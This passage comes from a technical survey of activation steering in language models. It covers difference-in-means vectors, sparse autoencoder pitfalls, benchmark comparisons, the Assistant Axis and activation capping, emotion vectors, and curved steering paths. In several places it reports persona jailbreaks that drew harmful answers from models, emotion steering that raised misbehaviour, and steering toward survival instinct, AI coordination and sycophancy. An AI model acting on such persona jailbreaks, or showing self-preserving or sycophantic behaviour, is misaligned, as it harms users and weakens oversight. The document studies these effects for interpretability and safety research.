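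Steering with the shared direction, which points towards correct answers, lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points on 1,273 new questions. Steering with the vectors for particular types of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. In the runs that Liu examined in detail, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but it pushed them towards one dominant option instead of correcting the model's mistakes.

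How Liu applied the vectors may explain the difference in results better than their directions do. If 88% of a vector's squared length lies along the shared direction, its cosine with that direction is about 0.94, so the two should have similar effects. But for the specific vectors, Liu first estimated which type of failure was likely and then steered at a layer chosen for that type. The results therefore don't show that the shared part is harmful and the rest harmless.

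Liu contrasts these vectors with a refusal vector that did steer the model and had a specificity of 0.999 out of 1. That figure means only that the refusal vector is almost perpendicular to the direction shared by the medical failures. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would score about as high, so it does not show that the refusal vector is free of confounds.

### Matching and balancing the examples

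Matching the inputs removes confounds that depend only on the input. It did not remove the label in Yuan and Vlachos's experiment because the label is part of the output.

It would be better to compute the difference between successes and failures separately for each correct label, then average the two differences. Let L be the average activation when the model answers "contradiction" minus the average when it answers "entailment". Success minus failure includes +L on contradictions and −L on entailments, so L cancels in the average, provided it is the same on both kinds of problem. The remaining vector contains whatever correct answers have in common regardless of the label.

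Yuan and Vlachos suggest this kind of balancing but do not test it. Testing it would have been difficult because their model made only about 30 mistakes on 11,427 entailments. An average over so few mistakes would be noisy, and balancing would carry that noise into the final vector. Harder entailment problems could produce more mistakes to average over.

Balancing does not always work, as Marks and Tegmark found with numerical comparisons and Tan and colleagues with answer letters.

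### Projecting out a known direction

If the researcher knows the direction of a confound, it is possible to remove it after computing the vector. For a confound direction u of length 1, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v·u)u

Projection works poorly when the confound overlaps with the target. In the earlier two-dimensional example, flattery was (1, 0) and politeness was (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out politeness turns the confounded vector (1.3, 0.4) into (0.64, −0.48), which contains one unit of flattery and −0.6 units of politeness. The corrected vector therefore reduces politeness instead of just removing the excess. Projecting politeness out of a clean flattery vector would give the same result.

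Yuan and Vlachos propose projecting out the label directions but do not report trying it. Liu tested something more drastic by removing the overthinking direction from the model's activations rather than from a steering vector. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points over ten attempts.

Liu offers two explanations, and the data fit both. Information about overthinking may overlap with information that the model needs to answer medical questions, or the direction itself may be necessary for correct reasoning. In either case, removing a direction that looks like a nuisance from the model may also remove something the model needs. Projecting it out of a steering vector is less risky, because the unsteered model stays the same.

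### Filtering activations before averaging

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to remove irrelevant features without naming them in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. Pass every positive and negative activation through a sparse autoencoder, which gives a strength for each feature in its dictionary.
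2. Find the k features whose average strengths differ most between the two groups.
3. Set all other features to zero and rebuild the activations, adding back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.
4. Compute the difference in means from the rebuilt activations.

Rebuilding is a weighted sum, so one can write the result directly. Let dⱼ be the autoencoder's direction for feature j, and let δⱼ be that feature's average strength in the positive texts minus its average in the negative texts. The filtered vector is

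v_k = v − Σ δⱼdⱼ

where the sum covers only the discarded features. The method therefore subtracts the smallest differences from the ordinary vector. This can reduce sampling noise and remove many small confounds. A large confound, such as the label in Yuan and Vlachos's data, would rank among the top k features and stay in the vector. So would any confound that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

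Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts in Llama 3.1 8B with 50 prompts each. Their success rate is the share of outputs showing the desired behaviour with steering, minus the share without steering. The last row gives arithmetic means.

| Concept | Unfiltered | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38% | 46% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
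| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| Short-sightedness | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Average | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

With the best k for each concept, filtering helped on five of the six concepts. But each prompt counts for 2 percentage points, so the improvement from 38% to 46% is a difference of four prompts. Choosing the best of four settings also favours filtering. With the same k for every concept, the average changed by −0.7 to +3.7 points, depending on k.

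Zhao and colleagues also amplified the discarded features, and steering generally became less successful as they did. Enough irrelevant material can therefore spoil a vector, but the amount in an ordinary vector may not have much effect.

### Why an SAE can misread a steering vector

Passing a finished steering vector through an SAE as if it were an activation can give a badly misleading list of what the vector contains. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows this with a corrigibility vector from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

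An SAE computes its feature strengths as

f(a) = σ(Wa + b)

where a is the activation, W is a matrix of weights, b is a learned constant for each feature, and σ sets low or negative values to zero. The SAE learns W and b from ordinary activations, which are much longer than steering vectors. When the input is a short steering vector, b largely determines the result.

Mayne and colleagues showed this by passing a vector of zeros through the SAE. Four of the zero vector's five strongest features were also among the five strongest for the corrigibility vector. The top feature had a strength of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, so we can infer almost nothing about corrigibility from its presence.

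Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share a large component that points strongly against the top feature's direction, and the SAE has learned to add a constant of 86.2 to compensate. Subtracting the means removes the shared component, but the SAE still adds the constant.

The SAE also cannot assign a negative strength to a feature, but a difference in means requires one for any feature that is more active in the negative texts. Among the features active on Mayne and colleagues' corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. Applying the SAE directly to the vector gives these features a strength of zero.

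When an SAE decomposition omits a feature that the steering vector points away from, it can also include an unrelated feature by mistake. In one example, a feature was active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so the vector pointed away from it. A second feature was rarely active on either set of prompts, but its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with the first. Pointing away from the first therefore meant pointing towards the second, so the SAE decomposition included the second as part of the vector.

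Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the feature strengths. This keeps the inputs similar to the SAE's training data and allows negative differences, but each pair then has two reconstruction errors. Zhao and colleagues' filtering follows the same order. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) also subtracts average feature strengths to build its steering vectors. Listing the features with the largest differences could help a researcher spot a confound, such as a feature for the word "contradiction" near the top.

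### How difference-in-means compares with SAEs and prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering towards them in *AXBENCH*. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer and 144 training examples per concept.

The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low. The table gives averages over the four layers.

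| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means was among the best detectors, but prompting steered far better. A classifier that only counts words did almost as well at detection as the methods that use activations, so detection in this benchmark requires little understanding of the concept.

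In the training data, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model to be steered wrote the negative ones. The positive examples came from whichever of three genres (text, code or mathematics) suited the concept, while the negative examples came from all three. The difference in means therefore also includes differences in style and often in genre. Wu and colleagues do not report how much this confound affects steering.

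The comparison may also be unfair to SAEs. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatically generated labels for SAE features, and a wrong label would make the SAE look worse than it is. Using the training examples to choose a feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Poor labels were therefore probably a large part of the detection problem.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got better results by labelling features using the tags people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, but still did worse than prompting. However, they first discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Wu and colleagues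 started from a fixed list of concepts, which is harder. The newer result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for any concept a researcher chooses.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's scoring to compare optimised SAE features with Contrastive Activation Addition. The task was to make answers match levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning goals from remembering to creating. At the "understand" level, the SAE method scored 0.950 and Contrastive Activation Addition 0.752. But optimising ordinary activations without an SAE scored 0.907, so most of the improvement may have come from the optimisation.

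Another benchmark, MIB, tests whether a method can find the parts of a model that cause its behaviour. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) summarises MIB's results as showing that supervised methods found these parts better than SAE features did.

### An SAE is one choice of features

Even a correct SAE decomposition does not show that its parts are the model's own features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful description of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

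The features that do recur across runs seem to matter more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. Unstable features individually have little effect and mostly respond to rare details of wording. But groups of unstable features can span the same small region of activation space in every run, even though each run divides that region differently. Two SAEs could therefore both show that a steering vector lies in this region but give different lists of the features that make up the vector.

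The features found also depend on the training data and the training method. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts and selections of data, and concludes that an SAE can function well without having reproducible features. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) notes that SAEs and a form of matrix factorisation, which is also unsupervised, generally find different features.

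These choices can also affect steering. Kaneko and colleagues built vectors from eight kinds of sparse dictionary and adjusted their strengths so that each changed the model's output distribution by the same amount. In GPT-2 Medium, the average change in the probability of positive sentiment ranged from 0.127 to 0.186, depending on the dictionary.

Researchers who use an SAE to look for confounds should therefore repeat the analysis with several SAEs and give more weight to features that recur. If features recur only as a group, reporting how much of the vector lies in their span is safer than naming individual features.

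## Which concepts have passed the strongest tests?

The best evidence for robustly encoded directions comes from four lines of work from 2025 and 2026 on the character that a model plays, meaning its personality, role and mood. None of the directions studied passes all five tests of stability, transfer, selectivity, uniqueness and privileged treatment by the model. A difference-in-means vector for the model's ordinary assistant character comes closest.

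### Personality traits and roles

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the researcher only has to describe a trait in ordinary language, and an automated procedure then builds a difference-in-means vector for it. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait, which is useful when further training has introduced an unwanted one. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far activations lie along the vector. A later study used the same procedure to build ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions of a standard personality model, and reported that adding and subtracting them combines traits.

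One vector can both detect and steer a trait, which is encouraging because vectors often do only one of these. But an automated procedure can put the same confound into every vector. For example, if asking for a trait always makes the answers more emphatic, all ten vectors will contain emphasis, and they will still combine additively.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method on a much larger scale. They tested 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 responses. A second language model judged how fully each response played the role, and Lu and colleagues discarded those that did not play it. They averaged the middle-layer activations over every token of the remaining responses. They also collected 1,200 responses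 in the model's default character, using instructions such as "Respond as yourself" or no instructions.

The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average of the role vectors:

v = μ_default − (1/R) Σᵣ μᵣ

Here R is the number of roles that the model fully played, and μᵣ is the mean activation for role r.

Lu and colleagues had a good reason to expect the Assistant Axis to matter, because a method that used no examples of the default character found a similar direction. They first ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors alone. The main component had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The order of the roles along it was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. When Lu and colleagues then placed the average of the default responses on this component, it fell within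 3% of the edge of the range that the roles covered. On the next nine components, it was at least 27% from either edge. The cosine between the main component and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

### What changes along the Assistant Axis

To test whether the axis has a causal effect, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models usually played while still presenting themselves as AI. They combined four instructions for each role with five questions such as "What is your name?" Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to drop the AI identity. Qwen, for instance, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

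The new identities were mostly human in Qwen, more often nonhuman in Gemma, and about evenly split in Llama. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. This variety is unsurprising because the negative side of the subtraction averages hundreds of roles and doesn't correspond to any one of them.

Lu and colleagues also used 1,100 jailbreak prompts, which tell the model to adopt a persona that is likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the harmful questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers. The axis is not just a refusal vector, because refusals rose only slightly and the models usually still answered, but harmlessly. For example, when an "eco-extremist" asked how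 to disrupt businesses, Llama suggested boycotts instead of vandalism.

A confound could explain some of the results on identity. The judge counted a role as fully played only if the response did not mention being an AI, so the axis contains the difference between responses that mention it and responses that don't. The axis may also contain the difference between following a role instruction and having none. One could check for the second difference by replacing the default responses with ones written under equally specific instructions that don't involve a role, such as to use short paragraphs.

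Results from base models, which have had no training as assistants, make a purely superficial explanation less likely. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then added it to the base versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions more often described a therapist or consultant and less often described a spiritual purpose. They also gave the speaker more agreeable traits. The prompts contained no role instruction, so the vector must represent something about helpful people. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant character builds on human types the model learned before assistant training.

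They also report that Gemma's base version has nearly the same principal components as its trained version. This is weaker evidence because they computed both sets of components from the same responses, so some of the similarity may come from the texts.

### From steering to capping

The axis also tracks changes that nobody deliberately induced. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. With all three simulated users, all three tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variance.

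A position far from the Assistant makes harmful behaviour more likely but does not determine it. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer an unrelated question in each of the 275 roles, then asked it harmful questions. The first answer's position correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful replies as the demon.

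To hold a model near its usual character, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. If v has length 1, capping replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

When the projection h·v is at least τ, the minimum is zero and the activation stays the same. When it is lower, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ. Ordinary steering adds the same amount of v to every activation, so capping disturbs normal activations less.

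Capping eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60%, though at least a quarter of the jailbreaks would still succeed. Performance did not fall overall on four tests covering instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The reduction may be slightly overstated, because Lu and colleagues tried many thresholds and layer ranges and chose the best trade-off on these same evaluations.

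Capping is stronger evidence than ordinary steering that the model's behaviour depends on the direction, because it restores a value the model normally has instead of pushing activations further than ordinary text would. However, the steering results compare the same vector at different strengths against a baseline without steering. Capping along random directions, with corrections of the same size, would show how much of the benefit is specific to this direction.

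Lu and colleagues also found that the main principal component worked as well as the Assistant Axis in their interventions. A cosine of 0.71 means that only about half of each vector's squared length lies along the other. That shared part may produce the whole effect, but in that case neither vector is itself the Assistant direction.

### Do emotion vectors contain more than vocabulary?

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by extracting directions from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises the main findings. Similar emotions had similar directions, and the main axes of variation roughly matched valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The model had separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker. The directions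 for the current speaker overlapped with those from the stories, so part of the representation carries over from third-person fiction to conversation. Steering changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved.

Sofroniew and colleagues tried to prevent the directions from merely representing words by forbidding the story writer to use the name of the emotion or its synonyms. But a story about a desperate man still differs from other stories in more than his emotion. In their example, the man has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, so the story contains many words that often occur near "desperate". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines whether the restriction is enough.

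The paper therefore repeats the procedure with static word vectors, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears and contain no model of a character or a situation. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify the emotion in a story, even when the topic was new and the story could not name the emotion. The vectors for the emotion words alone reproduced most of this result. Directions from whole stories had a 0.04 to 0.13 higher probability of ranking a matching story above a non-matching one than directions from single words. The original stories are not public, so this tests the procedure rather than Claude on the same texts.

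This criticism applies to detection, and static word vectors cannot explain why steering changes Claude's behaviour. But steering doesn't show what the vector contains. A vector that combines desperation with arrest and unemployment might increase misbehaviour through any of the three. Writing pairs of stories in which the same things happen to a character who is desperate in one and calm in the other would help. Most of the vocabulary would then cancel, and if the remaining vector represents the emotion, it should still have the same effect.

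It is also hard to judge whether the effect on misbehaviour counts against the vector's selectivity. Desperate people may be more willing to break rules, in which case the change is part of the concept of desperation. If a calmness vector built from stories about arrests had the same effect, the events in the stories would be a more likely cause than the emotion.

### A nonlinear method on 512 concepts

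The broadest evidence comes from *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), which used recursive feature machines instead of subtracting mean activations. This method learns which directions in activation space matter for predicting a label, and it needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

The method begins by predicting the label of an activation from its similarity to each labelled example, where the similarity between activations x and z is

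K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards that distance, and at first all directions count equally. After fitting the predictor f, the method measures how f changes around each of the n examples and updates the matrix:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The method then repeats both steps, giving more weight to directions along which the prediction changes sharply. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction along which the prediction changes most on average. If f were linear with weights w, M would equal wwᵀ and the method would return w. The method is therefore closer to a linear probe than to a difference in means, although it still adds a single direction to the activations at each layer.

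The study appeared in *Science* in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, with a larger set of 512 concepts. It reports that concept vectors transfer between human languages and that larger models are easier to steer. The transfer makes it less likely that a vector merely promotes particular English words, although a model may represent a word and its translation similarly. Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, told MIT News that models do not actively expose all the concepts they contain. The current method adds the same vector to every input, and UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* lists adapting it to specific inputs as a next step.

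These results support linear concept directions more than they support averaging. In the 2025 version, Beaglehole and colleagues report that earlier contrastive methods could not steer some of their concepts. But in a rerun of the 512-concept benchmark, the difference between methods appears much smaller.

### When averaging does almost as well

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report the rerun in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. The concepts are fears, places that someone loves, personas, kinds of expert, and moods. For each concept, they prepared 400 prompts about general statements such as "Life is what you make of it". Half began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." They computed the vectors from the difference between prompts with and without the instruction, and added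 one at every layer except the first.

Davarmanesh and colleagues varied which token they took the activations from. Every prompt in Llama 3.1 8B ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the label for the next speaker, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. The original benchmark used the closing marker throughout. The new method uses, at each layer, whichever of the four has the highest attention to the instruction.

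| Concepts | Mean difference, closing marker | Mean difference, chosen token | Recursive feature machine, closing marker | Recursive feature machine, chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 5.9% | 75.6% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Loved places | 15.4% | 77.3% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 48.9% | 60.2% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 43.1% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 97.1% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
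| Average | 42.1% | 74.4% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The choice of token mattered much more than the choice of method. A researcher using the closing marker would have concluded that the model had almost no directions for particular fears. With a better token, simple averaging steered fears slightly more often than the nonlinear method. Experts were the only group for which the nonlinear method kept a large lead.

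The benchmark also allows a fairer comparison between averaging and logistic regression, because Davarmanesh and colleagues gave every vector the same length. Logistic regression did slightly better at each of the four fixed tokens, but averaging did better with the chosen token, by 74.4% to 69.7%. The large advantage that Marks and Tegmark found for averaging in their smaller model did not reappear. This fits the suspicion that vector length explained part of that advantage, though the tasks are also very different.

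The percentages overstate how well steering would work for a user. GPT-4o judged whether the steered model's answers to five questions expressed the concept, and each question's score is the best across several steering strengths. If each of six strengths had an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one would pass 74% of the time. The scores therefore show whether some strength worked for each question, but it may be a different strength each time. They also don't measure what else the vector changed.

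Some answers are still impressively specific. When the researchers steered with a vector for fear of mushrooms, the model's answer was about a mushroom with a wavy, fuzzy cap. A general confound, such as a role-playing instruction, could not explain why the answer mentioned a mushroom. But the answer does not prove that the vector represents a fear. The question was already about fears, so a direction that promoted the word "mushroom" might also have passed the test.

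Davarmanesh and colleagues improved the nonlinear method by replacing the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention from the token to the instruction. An instruction about snakes, for example, should affect a question about fears more than a question about the colour of the sky. These graded labels raised the nonlinear method's average from 78.2% to 94.8%, and linear regression's from 50.8% to 83.5%. The standard difference in means cannot use them because it treats all positive examples alike, which could be a weakness when an instruction affects some prompts much more than others.

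The rerun gives mixed support for the claim that larger models are easier to steer. With yes-or-no labels, the average was 78.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, 83.0% in Llama 3.1 70B and 74.7% in Llama 3.3 70B. With graded labels, the averages were 94.8%, 72.5% and 83.0%, respectively. The researchers used different steering strengths for different models, which may explain some of these differences.

### Scores on the five tests

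"Open" in the table means that none of these results settles the question.

| Case | Stability | Transfer | Selectivity | Uniqueness | Privileged treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | Open | Partial: the vectors both steer and monitor | Open | Open | Partial: training can shift character along them |
| Assistant Axis | Partial: the main component is similar in three models | Strong: new prompts, conversations and base models | Partial: general abilities hold up, but the axis covers many traits | Doubtful: the main component works equally well | Partial: capping reduces harmful responses |
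| Emotion vectors | Open | Partial: directions from stories overlap with those in conversation | Open: vocabulary is a likely confound | Open | Open |
| 512 concepts | Open | Partial: new questions and other languages | Open | Open | Open |

The entry on training for persona vectors comes from Lu and colleagues' account of Chen and colleagues' work, which found that training often shifts a model's character in unexpected ways. Sampling noise in the Assistant Axis should be very small because each role has more than 1,000 responses. A stricter test of stability would build the axis once from each half of the role list, because the choice of roles determines what the default character is compared with.

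Uniqueness is the least tested property. Five extraction methods produced successful vectors for the 512 concepts, but success rates don't measure whether the vectors pointed in similar directions.

### What the successful concepts may have in common

Averaging seems to work best for concepts that affect a whole response, when the examples vary in everything else. This is an inference from a few successful cases, and none of these studies tested it. Lu and colleagues asked the same 240 questions for every role, so the subject of a question largely cancels out, and they averaged over every token in the response. The default character also lay at the edge of the range of roles, which should give a large separation.

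Variety probably matters more than the number of examples. For instance, Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector worked much better than their sycophancy vector, although it came from far fewer pairs.

Moods fit this explanation well, because a cheerful mood can show in an answer to any question, while a fear of marriage is relevant to few. In the 512-concept benchmark, averaging at the closing marker steered moods successfully 97% of the time but almost always failed for fears. With a better token, it succeeded for fears 76% of the time. Those vectors came from single tokens at the end of the prompt, so averaging over a whole response is not necessary.

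A short instruction can also evoke each of these concepts. A vector built from such instructions may reproduce only the instruction's effect. That would explain why it works on many questions, but the vector might then be weak evidence of how the model behaves without an instruction. To test whether the vectors work because the concepts are easy to evoke or because they affect every sentence, a researcher could compare equally easy-to-evoke concepts, some that affect every sentence and others that affect only a single choice, using the same number of examples and vectors of equal length.

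### The missing failures

Researchers rarely write up a concept that failed to steer, so the published successes overstate how often the method works. Studies that choose a long list of concepts in advance find lower success rates. Tan and colleagues found that several behaviours in their 40 datasets barely responded to steering. On the 512-concept benchmark, averaging failed for more than half of the concepts at the usual token and for about a quarter at the better token, even with generous scoring.

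In the same benchmark, most of the vectors for fears failed because of where the researchers had read the activations, and they worked when the researchers used a different token. An unpublished failure is therefore weak evidence against a concept. Publication bias hides failures in which the researcher missed a suitable direction as well as those in which the model has none.

Trying more tokens, layers and strengths can reveal a direction that a narrower search missed, but it also makes it more likely that some setting will succeed by chance. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried two versions of their attention rule. The mean difference scored 74.4% with the version based on the highest attention across prompts and 66.3% with the version based on the average. A fairer estimate would come from choosing the extraction rule on one set of concepts, applying it unchanged to another set, and publishing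 the result for every concept in the second set.

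## Is one straight direction enough?

One straight direction is often enough to switch a model between two behaviours, but it works badly for moving a model through a series of related values, such as the days of the week. Models seem to arrange such values along curves, and a straight line between two points on a curve passes outside the region where activations normally lie. So steering can go wrong even if the researcher chose the right token, balanced the examples and estimated both means precisely. Refusal is the best-known example of a concept with a single direction, but later work has found several directions that induce it.

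### Why a straight line can miss a curve

Adding a difference-in-means vector once moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one, whatever shape the activations form. But the vector is computed from only those two averages, so it contains no information about what lies between or beyond them.

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre. That point is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and 1.22 from Saturday, so it is not close to any day. Ordinary text would rarely produce such an activation, so training would have done little to make the later layers process it correctly.

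The size of the error depends on the length of the step. If two means are an angle θ apart on a circle of radius r, the midpoint of the line between them lies inside the circle by

r(1 − cos(θ/2)) ≈ rθ²/8

with θ in radians. The gap is 3% of the radius at 30 degrees, 13% at 60 degrees and 100% at 180 degrees. Halving a short step cuts the gap to about a quarter.

A curve can also make the average useless. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for "one day later" and pairs Monday with Tuesday, Tuesday with Wednesday, and so on through the week. Every day appears once on each side, so the two means are identical and the vector is zero, even if the model represents the days in perfect order around a circle. Using only Monday and Tuesday gives a nonzero vector, but on the opposite side of the circle it points from Friday towards Thursday. The full week is an extreme case of low directional agreement,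 so low agreement can be a sign that a concept does not lie along a line.

### Steering between two averages

Measuring this kind of distortion requires knowing the correct output at every point along the way. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task where this is known. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the distribution.

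The activations for lists of numbers formed a smooth curve as the mean rose from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. Linear probes could tell the nine means apart with an accuracy of 87% at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve. Linear probes can therefore distinguish a concept's values even when those values don't lie along one straight line.

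Sarfati and colleagues then subtracted the average activation for lists with a mean of 300 from the average for lists with a mean of 700, and added half the difference to activations from lists with a mean of 300. The aim was to move the model's predictions to around 500 while keeping their standard deviation at 100. The predictions did centre on 500, but were much more spread out. When the researchers instead moved the activations along a spline, a smooth curve fitted through the averages, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

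The straight vector changed the predicted average as intended, but it also changed how uncertain the prediction was, which is a failure of selectivity. It is less clear whether the vector pushed the model into a state it never normally enters. In another experiment, when the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle. The model may be in a similar state of uncertainty halfway along the straight line.

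The distortion doesn't follow from the concept of an average either. A normal distribution's logits are −(x − mean)²/(2 × 100²), plus a constant. Averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives

−½ [(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (2 × 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 × 100²) + constant

which is exactly the desired distribution. If the model's logits had matched the two normal distributions and depended linearly on the final activation, half of the mean difference would have worked perfectly. The extra spread must come from how this model approximates the distributions. For example, it may give very unlikely numbers more probability than a normal distribution would. Whether a straight line is good enough therefore has to be measured in each model.

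Following a curve does not always work. Sarfati and colleagues also built a curved path from their probes, and it kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

### From Monday to Thursday

The circle of weekdays also appears in a real model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface. For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a curve through the averages. Days and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer.

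For every pair of answers, they moved from one answer's average activation to the other's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. At each step, they replaced the model's activation with the point on the path. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens together were sometimes more probable than any single answer.

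The table shows how far the outputs strayed from the curve of ordinary outputs, summed along each path, and how well the distance between two average activations predicted the distance between the corresponding outputs.

| Task | Straying, straight path | Straying, curved path | Correlation with output distance, straight | Correlation with output distance, along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
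| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

On average, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on the straight path as on the curved one. Wurgaft and colleagues also used optimisation to find activations that would produce the ordinary sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the path through these activations matched the activation curve better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42), and the same was true for the other three tasks. This suggests that the later layers depend on the curve. However, the search was not fully independent, because the researchers ran it in part of the subspace where they had fitted the curve.

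Both paths start and end at the same activations, so the curve helps only with the values in between. It offers no advantage to someone who just wants the model to answer "Thursday". The experiment also replaces the whole activation, which discards the information specific to the prompt at the chosen layer. Ordinary steering adds a vector to each activation and so keeps most of that information. The comparison therefore does not show which method would better preserve the rest of an answer.

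### Curved steering for broader behaviours

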